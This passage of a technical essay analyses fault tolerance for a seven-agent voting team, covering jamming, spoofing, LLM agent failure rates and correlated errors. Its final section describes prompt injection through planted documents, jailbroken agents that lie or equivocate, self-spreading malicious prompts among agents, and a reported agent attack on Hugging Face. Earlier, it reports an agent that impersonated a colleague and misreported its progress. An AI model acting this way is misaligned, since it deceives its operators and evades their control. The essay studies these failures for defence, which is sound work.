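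A few lost messages can make many agents count as faulty. Schmid, Weiss and Keidar, in *Impossibility Results and Lower Bounds for Consensus Under Link Failures*, give an example with four processes, each of which misses one message. Whether one attributes each loss to the sender or the receiver, at most two processes still count as correct. Similarly, suppose each of the seven agents misses only the message from the agent numbered just before it, with Agent 1 missing Agent 7's. The team has lost 7 of its 42 messages, but at least four agents must count as faulty, one more than the omission model can tolerate.

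Which component is blamed for a lost message also determines who has to decide. Charron-Bost and Schiper, in *The Heard-Of Model*, consider a working processor that fails just once to get a message to each of its neighbours. If the sender is blamed, everyone except the sender must decide. If the receivers are blamed, only the sender must decide, so a single burst of noise could excuse six drones from following the vote. If the links are blamed, everyone must decide.

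The mismatch gets worse as teams grow. Schmid and colleagues derived an upper limit on the chance that a model with *f* omission-faulty processes fits a run in which every link loses messages independently. For 40 agents, *f* = 20, two rounds and a loss rate of 10 percent, their formula gives less than one in 10²³. (Their text attaches a similar figure to a loss rate of 1 percent, but at that rate the formula gives no useful limit.)

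### How many moving losses a team can survive

Santoro and Widmayer count lost messages instead of faulty agents. Their model limits the number of messages lost in each round, but the losses can occur anywhere in the network and in different places from round to round. The model also assumes that message delay has a known bound and that every agent works correctly.

If all *n* agents can message each other directly, they can reach unanimous agreement as long as no round loses more than *n* − 2 messages. For seven agents, that is 5 of the 42 messages in a round. If *k* agents know a verdict, they have *k*(7 − *k*) links to the agents that don't. There are at least six such links while any agent still lacks the verdict, so five losses can't stop it from reaching at least one more agent in each round.

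With *n* − 1 losses per round, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement among even ⌈*n*/2⌉ + 1 agents, which is five of the seven. A guarantee for four would add nothing, since at least four of seven agents always start with the same verdict. With one fewer loss per round, a protocol can guarantee agreement among all seven.

The agents can't reach agreement if the jammer may choose a different sender in each round. *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (Gafni and Losa, 2023) gives a short proof of this. If all six lost messages came from Agent 3 in every round, the other six agents could agree without it.

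Their proof begins much like that of Fischer and colleagues. It takes two starting states that differ only in one agent's verdict, say Agent 4's, but lead to opposite decisions if no messages are lost. If the jammer blocked all of Agent 4's messages, the other six agents would make the same decision from both states. So from one of the two states, the outcome depends on whether Agent 4's messages get through, and no agent can have decided yet.

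In the next round, the jammer can drop none of Agent 4's six messages, or one, or two, and so on up to all six. There are two possibilities:

- The loss-free outcome stays the same even after all six are lost. Agent 4's continued silence would still lead to the opposite decision, so the outcome still depends on Agent 4.
- The outcome switches somewhere along the way, between two cases that differ only in whether one receiver, say Agent 2, got the message. By the same argument as before, the outcome now depends on whether Agent 2 gets through in one of these cases.

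Either way, the jammer can leave the decision open for another round, and it can repeat this forever.

Gafni and Losa also proved that, for three or more processes, this system is equivalent to an asynchronous system in which one process may crash, in the sense that each can simulate the other. So a jammer that can silence one sender per round removes the whole benefit of a known delay bound, which would otherwise let seven agents survive six crashes.

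The team can tolerate even fewer lost messages when each drone can reach only a few others. Santoro and Widmayer's guarantee then covers one fewer loss per round than the number of links that must be cut to split the network. Seven drones in a ring can tolerate one loss per round, while seven that communicate only through a central relay can tolerate none. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review of research on drone teams, also warns that the failure of one relay can split a swarm.

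Schmid and colleagues found that a team can still reach agreement with far more lost messages if the losses are spread across agents. If each agent loses at most *f*ₛ outgoing and *f*ᵣ incoming messages per round, agreement among *n* agents requires *n* > *f*ₛ + *f*ᵣ. Seven agents can each lose three messages in each direction, so up to 21 of the 42 messages sent in every round may be lost.

This works because agents relay what they hear. Agent 1's verdict reaches at least four agents, counting Agent 1. In the next round, Agent 7 hears from at least four agents, counting itself. Any two groups of four out of seven agents share at least one member, so an agent that knows the verdict passes it to Agent 7.

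Per-agent limits also fit random losses better. If each message independently has a 10 percent chance of being lost, a round stays within the five-loss limit about 76 percent of the time and within the per-agent limits at least 98 percent of the time. Per-agent limits don't fit an agent that the jammer silences completely. Schmid and colleagues suggest counting such an agent as faulty in the traditional sense, which works if the jammer stays on the same target.

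### Waiting out the interference

The bounds so far guarantee a decision only if every round stays within the limit. Real interference comes and goes, so a team may prefer a protocol that never lets agents make conflicting decisions, however bad the interference, and finishes once conditions improve.

Charron-Bost and Schiper's Heard-Of model suits this approach. For each agent in each round, it records only the set of agents from which a message arrived, without classifying any component as faulty. The designer states what these sets must look like for the protocol to finish.

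In their simplest protocol, OneThirdRule, an agent acts only in rounds in which it hears from more than 2*n*/3 agents, counting itself, which means at least five of seven. It then adopts the most common verdict, breaking ties by a fixed order. If more than 2*n*/3 of the verdicts match, it decides. Suppose Agent 1 has heard five agents say "approve" and decides. Any agent that later hears from five can find at most two "rejects" among them, so it adopts "approve" as well. If too few messages arrive, the agents keep their current verdicts. The protocol finishes once all agents have heard from the same group of at least five in one round and each agent has again heard from at least five in some later round.

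Another of their protocols, LastVoting, needs only a majority (four of seven) but relies on a coordinator. The coordinator must hear from a majority twice in one four-round phase, and every agent must hear from the coordinator. A jammer that keeps silencing whichever drone is coordinating can therefore delay the vote.

In *Randomization Can Be a Healer*, Moniz, Neves and colleagues designed a randomized protocol for wireless networks. At least *k* agents, a majority, must decide, and the others may stay undecided but may not decide differently. In odd phases, an agent keeps a verdict only if more than half of all agents sent it, and otherwise has no preference. In even phases, an agent decides if more than half sent the same verdict. It adopts a preference if it hears even one, and flips a coin if it hears none. An agent that has fallen behind copies the state of any more advanced agent it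 hears.

The protocol makes progress in any round in which the number of lost messages is at most

⌈*n*/2⌉(*n* − *k*) + *k* − 2

One way to read this formula is that the first term counts the losses needed to cut off the *n* − *k* agents that needn't decide, since four losses stop one of seven agents from hearing a majority. The remaining *k* − 2 losses are one too few to block all messages from one of the other *k* agents to the rest of that group. If enough rounds stay within the limit, the protocol finishes with probability 1, because the agents' coin flips eventually match.

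| Model or protocol | Limit | For seven agents | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Widmayer | at most *n* − 2 losses per round | 5 of 42 messages | no deterministic guarantee |
| Schmid and colleagues | *n* > *f*ₛ + *f*ᵣ | 3 outgoing and 3 incoming per agent | no deterministic guarantee |
| OneThirdRule | hear more than 2*n*/3 | 5 agents | delay, but no conflict |
| LastVoting | coordinator hears more than *n*/2 and all hear it | 4 agents | delay, but no conflict |
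| Moniz and colleagues | ⌈*n*/2⌉(*n* − *k*) + *k* − 2 losses | 14 if four must decide, 11 if five must, 5 if all must | delay, but no conflict |

Moniz and colleagues count 49 transmissions instead of 42 because each agent also sends to itself. Random choices don't raise the limit of five losses if all seven agents must decide. If it's enough for five agents to decide, random choices let the team make progress with 11 losses instead of five. The protocol also suits radio because one broadcast reaches every drone in range, so each agent broadcasts only once per round.

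### A jammer is not a loss rate

Suppose the drones transmit in turn, each in its own time slot. A jammer that reaches all the receivers and transmits only during Agent 3's slot destroys all six copies of Agent 3's message. It transmits a seventh of the time, so the average loss rate is 14 percent. If the same share of messages were lost independently at random, some agent would lose all six copies of its message in only about one round in 17,000. The jammer can cause this in every round, and can choose a different agent each time.

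A test at a loss rate of 14 percent would therefore reveal little about this attack. In the fault model, the jammer is an adversary restricted to omissions. It can only cause losses that could also occur by chance, but it can produce the most harmful pattern every time.

Gafni and Losa's worst case also assumes that the jammer knows whose message is decisive. Encryption hides the votes, and a secret, changing slot order hides whose turn it is, so a real jammer would often have to guess. That makes it more likely to delay a decision than to prevent one forever. But a jammer with enough power can still block every slot, and then no protocol can help the team.

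Most of the recent experiments measure how message loss affects average performance. *SwarmDrive* (2026) modelled cars that share what they see at an intersection where the view is blocked. Their success rate fell from 95.3 percent with no packet loss to 85.9 percent at 20 percent loss and 76.9 percent at 40 percent. The decline was gradual because a car that misses messages can rely on its own judgement, an option that agents lack when they must all reach the same decision.

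*SwarmDrive* also found that larger teams can jam their own communications. In a model where crowding increases interference, packet loss rose from 0.6 percent with two cars to 6.6 percent with four and 18.6 percent with eight. Teams of three or four cars had the most success. Adding agents to tolerate more failures may therefore cause more omissions.

*Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) tested drone interceptors at packet losses of up to 80 percent. At losses of 20 to 40 percent, teams that coordinated in packs kept a success rate of 85 to 90 percent, compared with 45 to 50 percent for traditional pursuit, but both methods' success rates fell sharply when losses exceeded 60 percent. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) compared independent losses with bursts of losses in teams of language-model agents defending a perimeter. For the team that decided by consensus, the estimated difference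 between the two kinds of loss was −2, with an interval from −17 to +13, so the experiment couldn't establish whether bursts were worse. Neither kind of loss is chosen by an opponent.

Training against simulated jamming comes closer. The 2026 review of drone teams cites a study in which learned coordination achieved a 40 percent higher mission success rate under jamming than traditional protocols. The review also describes drones that coordinate without messages, which makes them immune to jamming of their links but less efficient at coordinating. Seven agents with private verdicts couldn't vote this way.

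### Agents that silence themselves

A drone that hears only some of its peers may pass on incomplete information. In Loss and Stern's protocol for mixed failures, agents that miss messages detect this and stop sending. Suppose the designer of the seven-agent team allows for one Byzantine agent, two with send omissions and two with receive omissions.

At most three agents can then fail to send their messages. An agent that hears from fewer than four, counting itself, must have missed a message from an agent whose sending works. It concludes that its own reception is faulty and becomes what Loss and Stern call a zombie. It stops sending, and the others no longer rely on it to reach the right decision.

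An agent can't tell on its own that its outgoing messages are being lost, so its peers confirm what they receive. If at least four active peers report that they heard nothing from it, at least one of them is neither Byzantine nor losing incoming messages, so the agent's own messages must be getting lost. The agent then becomes a ghost, which means it stops sending but keeps listening and still reaches the same decision as the rest.

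A ghost may have sent a vote to only one peer before it noticed the problem, and that peer might act on that vote. The protocol therefore has each sender repeat its message if it hasn't become a ghost, and everyone who heard the message the first time forwards it. A peer counts the vote with full confidence only if it hears the sender both times, because it then knows that the message will reach every agent with working reception.

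This approach requires extra rounds and leaves fewer agents active. In the worst case, two agents are zombies, two are ghosts and one is Byzantine, which leaves two correct agents to decide the vote. The zombies can't be relied on to act on the result, and the ghosts' verdicts may not count. An agent that goes silent because of jamming stays silent for the rest of the run, even if the jamming lasted one round, so a jammer that moves from drone to drone can use up the allowance for faulty agents.

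Exceeding the allowance by one jammed agent can be much worse. If the jammer blocks the messages of three agents instead of two, and the Byzantine agent stays silent, each of the remaining three hears from only three agents, counting itself, and concludes that its own reception has failed. All three then silence themselves, although nothing is wrong with them.

Charron-Bost and Schiper describe a gentler method for send omissions, in which the agent keeps sending and the peers that notice its failures ignore it. The agent doesn't have to silence itself, but the method still excludes it permanently.

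*Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025) tested a form of withdrawal on small physical Crazyflie drones that followed ground vehicles. The drones didn't know in advance where the danger zones were. A drone that permanently lost communication couldn't warn its teammates about the attacker's location, so it stopped tracking and circled the estimated centre of the zone.

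Other designers let the agent continue when it loses contact. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can complete a strike after Russian jamming has cut the link to the operator. Jamming the link then doesn't prevent the strike, but it also means the drone can't receive an order to abort. Whether an agent should stop or continue when it receives no messages depends on which mistake would be worse, and the fault model doesn't include that information.

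### Where jamming ends and spoofing begins

Jamming satellite navigation removes an input that all the drones use, but doesn't remove any messages between them. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) simulated this outdoors by simultaneously switching three hovering drones to a method that used no satellite data. The group drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres per second, but kept its formation without colliding because the drones could still measure their positions relative to each other. Losing the satellite input is still an omission failure, but it affects every drone at once.

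Spoofing replaces the true signal with a false one. A spoofed drone computes the wrong position and reports it to its peers in a well-formed message. The omission model doesn't cover this, even though the attacker again uses only a radio, and it doesn't cover forged commands either. Santoro and Widmayer use "addition" for a message that arrives although nobody in the system sent it, and "corruption" for a message whose content changes on the way.

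If links can alter and insert messages as well as lose them, the team can tolerate far fewer faults. Seven agents can reach unanimity with two faulty transmissions per round, but with three they can't guarantee that even five of them will agree. Under the per-agent limits of Schmid and colleagues, the team needs *n* > 4*f* if each agent may have *f* such faults in each direction, so seven agents can tolerate one per agent instead of three.

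With signatures, the omission model covers forged commands again, because a drone discards any command without a valid signature and the forgery does no more harm than noise. The drone also has to check when the command was signed, or an attacker can replay an old "approve". The team's signatures don't help against false navigation signals, because a spoofed drone will sign its wrong position with a valid key.

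Comparing positions can help drones withstand spoofing. *SwarmRaft* (2025) simulated swarms of 3 to 17 drones in which up to eight reported false positions and distances. With *n* = 2*f* + 1, the swarm reduced the position error even when nearly half its drones were under attack. But the simulation chose the spoofed drones at random. A real transmitter may deceive every drone within range, so if four of seven drones fly close together, one signal can deceive the majority.

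## Buggy agents, stalls and wrong answers

Agents also fail when nobody interferes with them. A language model can get stuck in a loop, return nothing, skip part of its task or confidently give a wrong answer. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a taxonomy of such failures, drawn from more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and failures to check the result.

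These groups help a developer find the cause of a failure. A fault model depends on what reaches the other agents, and one group can contain several fault classes. A breakdown between agents could mean that Agent 3 never sent its verdict, which is an omission, or that it sent a verdict on the wrong change, which is a value failure.

### What the other agents receive

The table sorts common failures by their effect on the rest of the team. Value failures count as Byzantine faults.

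| Failure of one agent | What its peers receive | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Its program stops with an error | nothing more | crash, or fail-stop if other software reliably reports it |
| It loops or waits forever | nothing, or endless status messages | crash, if it never sends anything wrong |
| It takes too long | a correct verdict after the deadline | timing |
| Its answer is empty or unreadable | nothing, once software discards the answer | omission |
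| It skips a report that it owes | a gap | omission |
| It meets an obstacle and votes without mentioning it | a normal-looking verdict | omission or value failure |
| It is confidently wrong | the same wrong verdict for everyone | value failure |

The fault class of an unreported obstacle depends on what a vote means. Suppose Agent 3 can't open the test log but votes "approve" anyway. If a vote only expresses an opinion, the other agents are missing one message about the log. If the specification lets an agent vote only after it has read the log, "approve" is a false statement, and a protocol designed for omissions doesn't protect against it.

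A looping agent may still send messages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A peer that only checked for heartbeats would have classified this agent as healthy. Detecting the stall requires a deadline for the result itself. The agent had also altered a shared user directory, which a protocol for crashes isn't designed to handle.

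The harness, the software that prepares a model's input, runs its tools and passes on its output, can turn a mild failure into a worse one. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A crash inside the system became a value failure for anyone who relied on the answer. If the harness had reported the crash instead, the failure would have been close to fail-stop.

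A wrong verdict usually reaches every peer in the same form, because the model writes one message and ordinary software copies it. Retries can break this pattern. Wang and colleagues point out that the model generates a request afresh each time, so a retry may differ from the original. If Agent 5 loses its connection halfway through a broadcast and its harness calls the model again for the verdict, three peers may get "approve" and three "reject". The harness can prevent this accidental equivocation by storing the first verdict and resending it.

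### How common each failure is

Crashes make up a small share of failures in recent counts. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a suite of example multi-agent systems and classified the failures. Missing or underspecified output accounted for 47.6 percent of them, wrong facts for 27.7 percent, empty answers for 16.0 percent, program errors for 6.4 percent and time-outs for 1.9 percent. About three quarters of the failures gave no outward sign of a problem.

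Program errors and time-outs, the failures closest to a crash, add up to 8 percent. Including empty answers raises the total to 24 percent if the receiving software treats them as silence. If the only permitted answers are "approve" and "reject", the software can also discard any reply that contains neither. Even if this check caught every underspecified output, coverage would be about 0.72, below the 0.88 at which two agents matched four in the earlier comparison.

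Strict formats also cause failures. According to *MASLab* (2025), replies in the wrong format caused between 22 and 57 percent of the AgentVerse framework's failures on three benchmarks, and wrong answers caused the rest.

The mix of faults also depends on the model. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain, while GPT-4o mini tended to give a wrong fact. Replacing one with the other could therefore change the fault class even if the rest of the system stayed the same. The boundaries between categories are also blurry. Language models sorted the failures, and when one system replied that its tools couldn't find the answer, one judge labeled the reply an empty answer and another labeled it a wrong fact.

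A common remedy for a crash is to restart the component from a saved state. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs in detail and estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way into a run and became visible much later. In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it.

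### Agents that negotiate their own agreement

Agents that never crash or lie can still fail to reach a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents the simple task of agreeing on a number. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

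Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs without hostile agents ended in valid agreement, even though the network delivered every message on time. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 percent. Across both models, success fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of 16. Most of the unsuccessful runs lost liveness, stalling until time ran out, and few violated safety by ending in a wrong decision.

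An ordinary program would have finished after one exchange of messages, since every agent could have collected all the starting numbers and taken the smallest. The classical theorems show that a suitable protocol exists, but these agents didn't have one. The flaw was in the design, which left them to find a common rule as they went along. No agent crashed, lost a message or set out to mislead the others, so raising *f* would not have helped.

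Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 percent of runs to 59.1 percent, even though none were present in either case. An engineer who wants to guard against Byzantine agents may do better to choose a quorum size that tolerates them than to warn about them in the prompt.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Even one made the success rate collapse, although hostile agents had to send every peer the same message. Stalls again caused most of the damage. The stopping rule probably contributed. It requires a two-thirds majority, so when three or four hostile agents vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round.

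Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a similar game with 15 honest agents running an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. In each batch of ten runs without hostile agents, the group agreed in six to nine. The rules made agreement easier, since any common number counted, there was no vote to stop, and agents were prompted to move towards the bulk of the proposals.

Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter, ordinary code that removes the highest and lowest proposals before passing the rest to the model. With six proposals removed from each end and no hostile agents, success rose from six runs in ten to all ten. The filter also restored nearly complete agreement when hostile agents were present. But those agents had no information about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which it is designed to remove. An adversary that stayed within the honest agents'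 range might get past it.

### Stronger models and premature agreement

Berdoz's results come from small 2025 models, and a stronger model did much better in a harder game. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network where each saw only its neighbours' choices. All 36 had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. An agent earned £0.20 if the group agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group agreed on the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree.

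Six open models reached agreement in 7.6 percent of 2,160 games, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 71 percent of 180. The comparison understates the gap, because only the open models played games in which an agent could message the whole network, the condition that helped them most. ChatGPT gave up its preferred colour more readily and followed the majority of its neighbours more closely. The shape of the network still mattered, since ChatGPT never succeeded when the agents formed nine tight groups of four and couldn't send messages, but succeeded in 86 percent of its other 150 games.

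Small models can also coordinate well when the decision involves few agents. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that wanted the same goal had to settle who would get it without discussing it. Most conflicts involved two agents. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed in the first round on more than 90 percent of conflicts, and with Gemma 4 12B they agreed on 99 percent. A fixed rule based on the agents' numbers settles every conflict immediately, but for all seven models, the teams finished sooner on average when the model decided. Letting code decide can therefore guarantee agreement but reduce quality.

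Agents that agree easily can cause the opposite problem when there is a right answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. It found premature consensus in 71 percent of them, compared with 20 percent of successful debates, and agents clinging to a wrong framing of the problem in 60 percent, compared with 8 percent. Many of the failures appeared in the second round, once the agents had seen each other's answers.

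In Berdoz's game, any honest agent's starting number was acceptable, so a group could fail only by stalling, splitting or settling on a number that no honest agent had started with. The debating teams could meet every condition for agreement and still be wrong. The seven agents avoid the second-round effect if they fix their verdicts before exchanging messages and then count those verdicts without further debate. This does not protect them from errors that several of them make independently of any discussion.

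### Can a wrong answer count as a crash?

Patel and colleagues at the agent-software vendor Lyzr argue that voting can make such errors extremely rare. Their system divides a task into small steps, gives each step to several models, groups the answers by meaning and chooses one from the largest group. Patel and colleagues treat model errors as crash faults because models don't try to defeat the vote. They conclude that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough, instead of the 3*f* + 1 needed for Byzantine failures.

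But a crash gives no answer, while an error gives a wrong one. If errors really were crashes, any answer that arrived would be correct, and five agents would fail only when all five crashed. With a failure rate of 5 percent each, that would happen on about three in 10 million tasks. Patel and colleagues instead count a failure whenever at least three of the five are wrong:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

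This gives 0.12 percent, and it is the right calculation for wrong answers, not for crashes.

The figure of 2*f* + 1 is also correct, but it follows from Schneider's rule for replicas with a reliable voter, not from treating errors as crashes. In Patel and colleagues' system, the voter is partly a language model, which picks the final answer from the largest group. An engineer who took the crash label literally and connected the agents through Raft would have no protection against a leader that proposed a wrong answer.

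The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and diverse. Patel and colleagues put the chance that all the wrong agents give the same wrong answer at no more than 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of possible answers. If the only possible answers are "approve" and "reject", *m* is 2 and the limit is 1. All the wrong agents then vote the same way, so the assumption of diverse errors offers no protection.

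Their system can request more answers, up to 13, when a vote is unclear. By default, it accepts an answer once 60 percent of the agents support it. In a yes-or-no vote among five agents, one side always has at least three votes, or 60 percent, so the system would never request more. Elsewhere, they count a three-to-two split as unclear, which would require a higher threshold. Even a larger sample wouldn't correct an error that nearly all the models share.

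### What shared errors do to the majority

Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors. With probability ρ, all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. If *p* is the error rate of one agent and *P* the result for independent agents, the majority is wrong with probability

(1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*

Patel and colleagues report a ρ of about 0.4 for copies of one model and 0.08 for models from different families. Other researchers have measured higher values across families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Chen measured 0.46 between families on a mixture of benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder test. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 for text answers, about three times Patel and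 colleagues' value. The table applies the formula to five agents that each err on 5 percent of tasks.

| Correlation ρ | Measured between | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | assumed independence | 0.12% |
| 0.08 | different families, by the vendor | 0.51% |
| 0.25 | pairs of models judging claims | 1.3% |
| 0.39 | nine judges from seven families | 2.0% |
| 0.46 | different families, mixed benchmarks | 2.4% |

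At a correlation of 0.39, the majority is wrong 17 times as often as it would be if the agents' errors were independent. It is still wrong less often than a single agent, which is wrong on 5 percent of tasks. These values are rough because the correlations come from tests with various error rates. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the items, many of which also divided human annotators.

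Patel and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound, but the majority can be wrong more often than it allows. Suppose that whenever any of the five agents err, exactly three do, and every trio is equally likely. If each agent has an error rate of 5 percent, the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.47. The majority is then wrong on 8.3 percent of tasks, more often than a single agent, while the formula gives 2.4 percent.

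Patel and colleagues claim that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this contradicts their own formula. At that correlation, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5 percent, and the target is 3.4 errors per million steps. For 13 agents with a 5 percent error rate, the correlation would have to stay below about 0.00005 to meet the target. At the reported correlation of 0.08, the formula gives about 4,000 errors per million steps, but Patel and colleagues report reaching 3.4. The reported correlation and error rate could both be right only if the agents that err together are almost always too few to win the vote.

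Direct tests show larger clusters of shared errors. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

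Multiple-choice questions can hide errors that models share. In one of Chen's tests, which used multiple-choice science questions, the models never all failed the same question. When Chen asked the same kind of question without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of questions. On programming tasks, the figure was 7.9 percent.

When models get a question wrong, they also often choose the same wrong answer, even when several are available. In one set of results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The companies have announced no direct link between the two models. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so using better models may reduce the number of errors without making them more independent.

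Kohli converts the average correlation φ into an effective number of independent votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges. With φ = 0.39, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes and seven as 2.1. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise the effective number above 2.6.

The two extra agents in the team of seven therefore add little. If errors were independent, going from five agents to seven would cut the majority's error rate from 0.12 to 0.02 percent, but at a correlation of 0.39 the rate stays at about 2 percent. Better evidence may help more than extra votes. Pitre and colleagues found that increasing a debating team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, whereas letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions.

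## Jailbroken agents under an outsider's control

Looking up documents made the debating teams more accurate, but a document can also carry an outsider's instructions. Suppose someone hides a note in the files that Agent 6 reads while it examines the change, and Agent 6 follows the note instead of its operators. Agent 6 is now jailbroken. The outsider decides how it votes, even though its model and software are unchanged.

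### What an outsider can do with one agent

Protocols for crashes and omissions don't protect against Agent 6 lying about its verdict or the test results. If Agent 6 can write to its peers one at a time, it can also equivocate by sending them conflicting messages. It signs everything with its own valid key, so checking signatures doesn't reveal that an outsider controls it.

The outsider can also choose when Agent 6 lies. The agent can vote honestly on a hundred changes and then lie about the one on which its peers are split three to three. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either time. A good voting record is therefore weak evidence that Agent 6 is still under its operators' control.

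Only the Byzantine model allows for all of this. If the agents sign their votes, the authenticated version is enough, as long as the outsider holds only Agent 6's key. Seven agents can then tolerate two jailbroken members, or three if they can rely on messages arriving within a known time limit.

In the number game run by Berdoz and colleagues, hostile agents mainly caused stalls, but it made no difference which number won. An outsider who takes over Agent 6 probably wants a particular change approved.

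### Messages that corrupt their readers

In the classical model, any number of false reports from a traitor may lead a loyal general to a bad decision, but they can't make the general abandon the algorithm and start lying to others. A language model, however, reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a message from Agent 6 can change what Agent 4 does next. Agent 6 can even persuade Agent 4 to sign a message, so it doesn't need to forge Agent 4's signature.

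The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two demonstrations of this kind of spread from 2024. In Prompt Infection, a compromised agent copied a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. In Agent Smith, a manipulated image spread through the memories and conversations of agents that could process images. In 2025, researchers tracked malicious instructions over several hops and found that defences against them could make the agents worse at working together.

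*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily corruption passes between agents, using ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. The researchers used an automated search to find wordings that spread well, then planted one in a team of six coding agents. A harmful ideology about AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely.

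In a second experiment, pairs of agents met briefly and then lost their conversation history, keeping only their files. This time the planted text was an instruction to do something, such as create an advertisement or run an unknown program. Newly infected agents passed it on in about half their meetings, and the rate stayed roughly constant from one hop to the next. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when the experimenters had put it in the agent's standing instructions.

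If a carrier passes an idea on with probability *p* at each meeting, the idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* agents. When *p* is one half, the threshold is two agents. In a full exchange among seven agents, Agent 6 reaches six peers and would corrupt three of them on average, so the outsider would control four of the seven.

Real teams of agents should resist infection better than the ones in this experiment. Agents with tasks were less susceptible than idle ones, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infections. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. When the researchers moved the experiment to a simulated social network, they found no text that spread well by persuasion alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

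The warning's effect is compatible with the earlier finding that mentioning Byzantine agents in the prompt made agreement less likely, because the two experiments measured different things. A warning can keep Agent 4 from obeying Agent 6 and still make Agent 4 too suspicious to settle on a common number. An engineer who wants both protection and agreement could put the warning in the prompt and have ordinary software count the votes.

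Agents may be most vulnerable when they take over unfinished work. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave four models a work history that ended just before a prohibited action and told them only to continue. The models carried out the action in 40 to 95 percent of cases, compared with a harm rate of 0 to 5 percent on normal tasks. Their rates were also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the same action directly. Each model faced 20 scenarios once, so the smallest of these differences reflects a single scenario. The history also appeared to be the model's own, and a message from a peer may have less influence.

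A designer may not know which agents can reach each other. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate test environments with a common tool's default settings and passed data between them over a shared network. Another tool gave each project its own network, which blocked the transfer.

Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI's automated attack-testing system found text that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation.

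Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. In 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood, cited by Wu and colleagues, counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, not to an outsider. The agents may have recruited each other, found the board independently, or received similar inputs.

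### When the number of faulty agents grows

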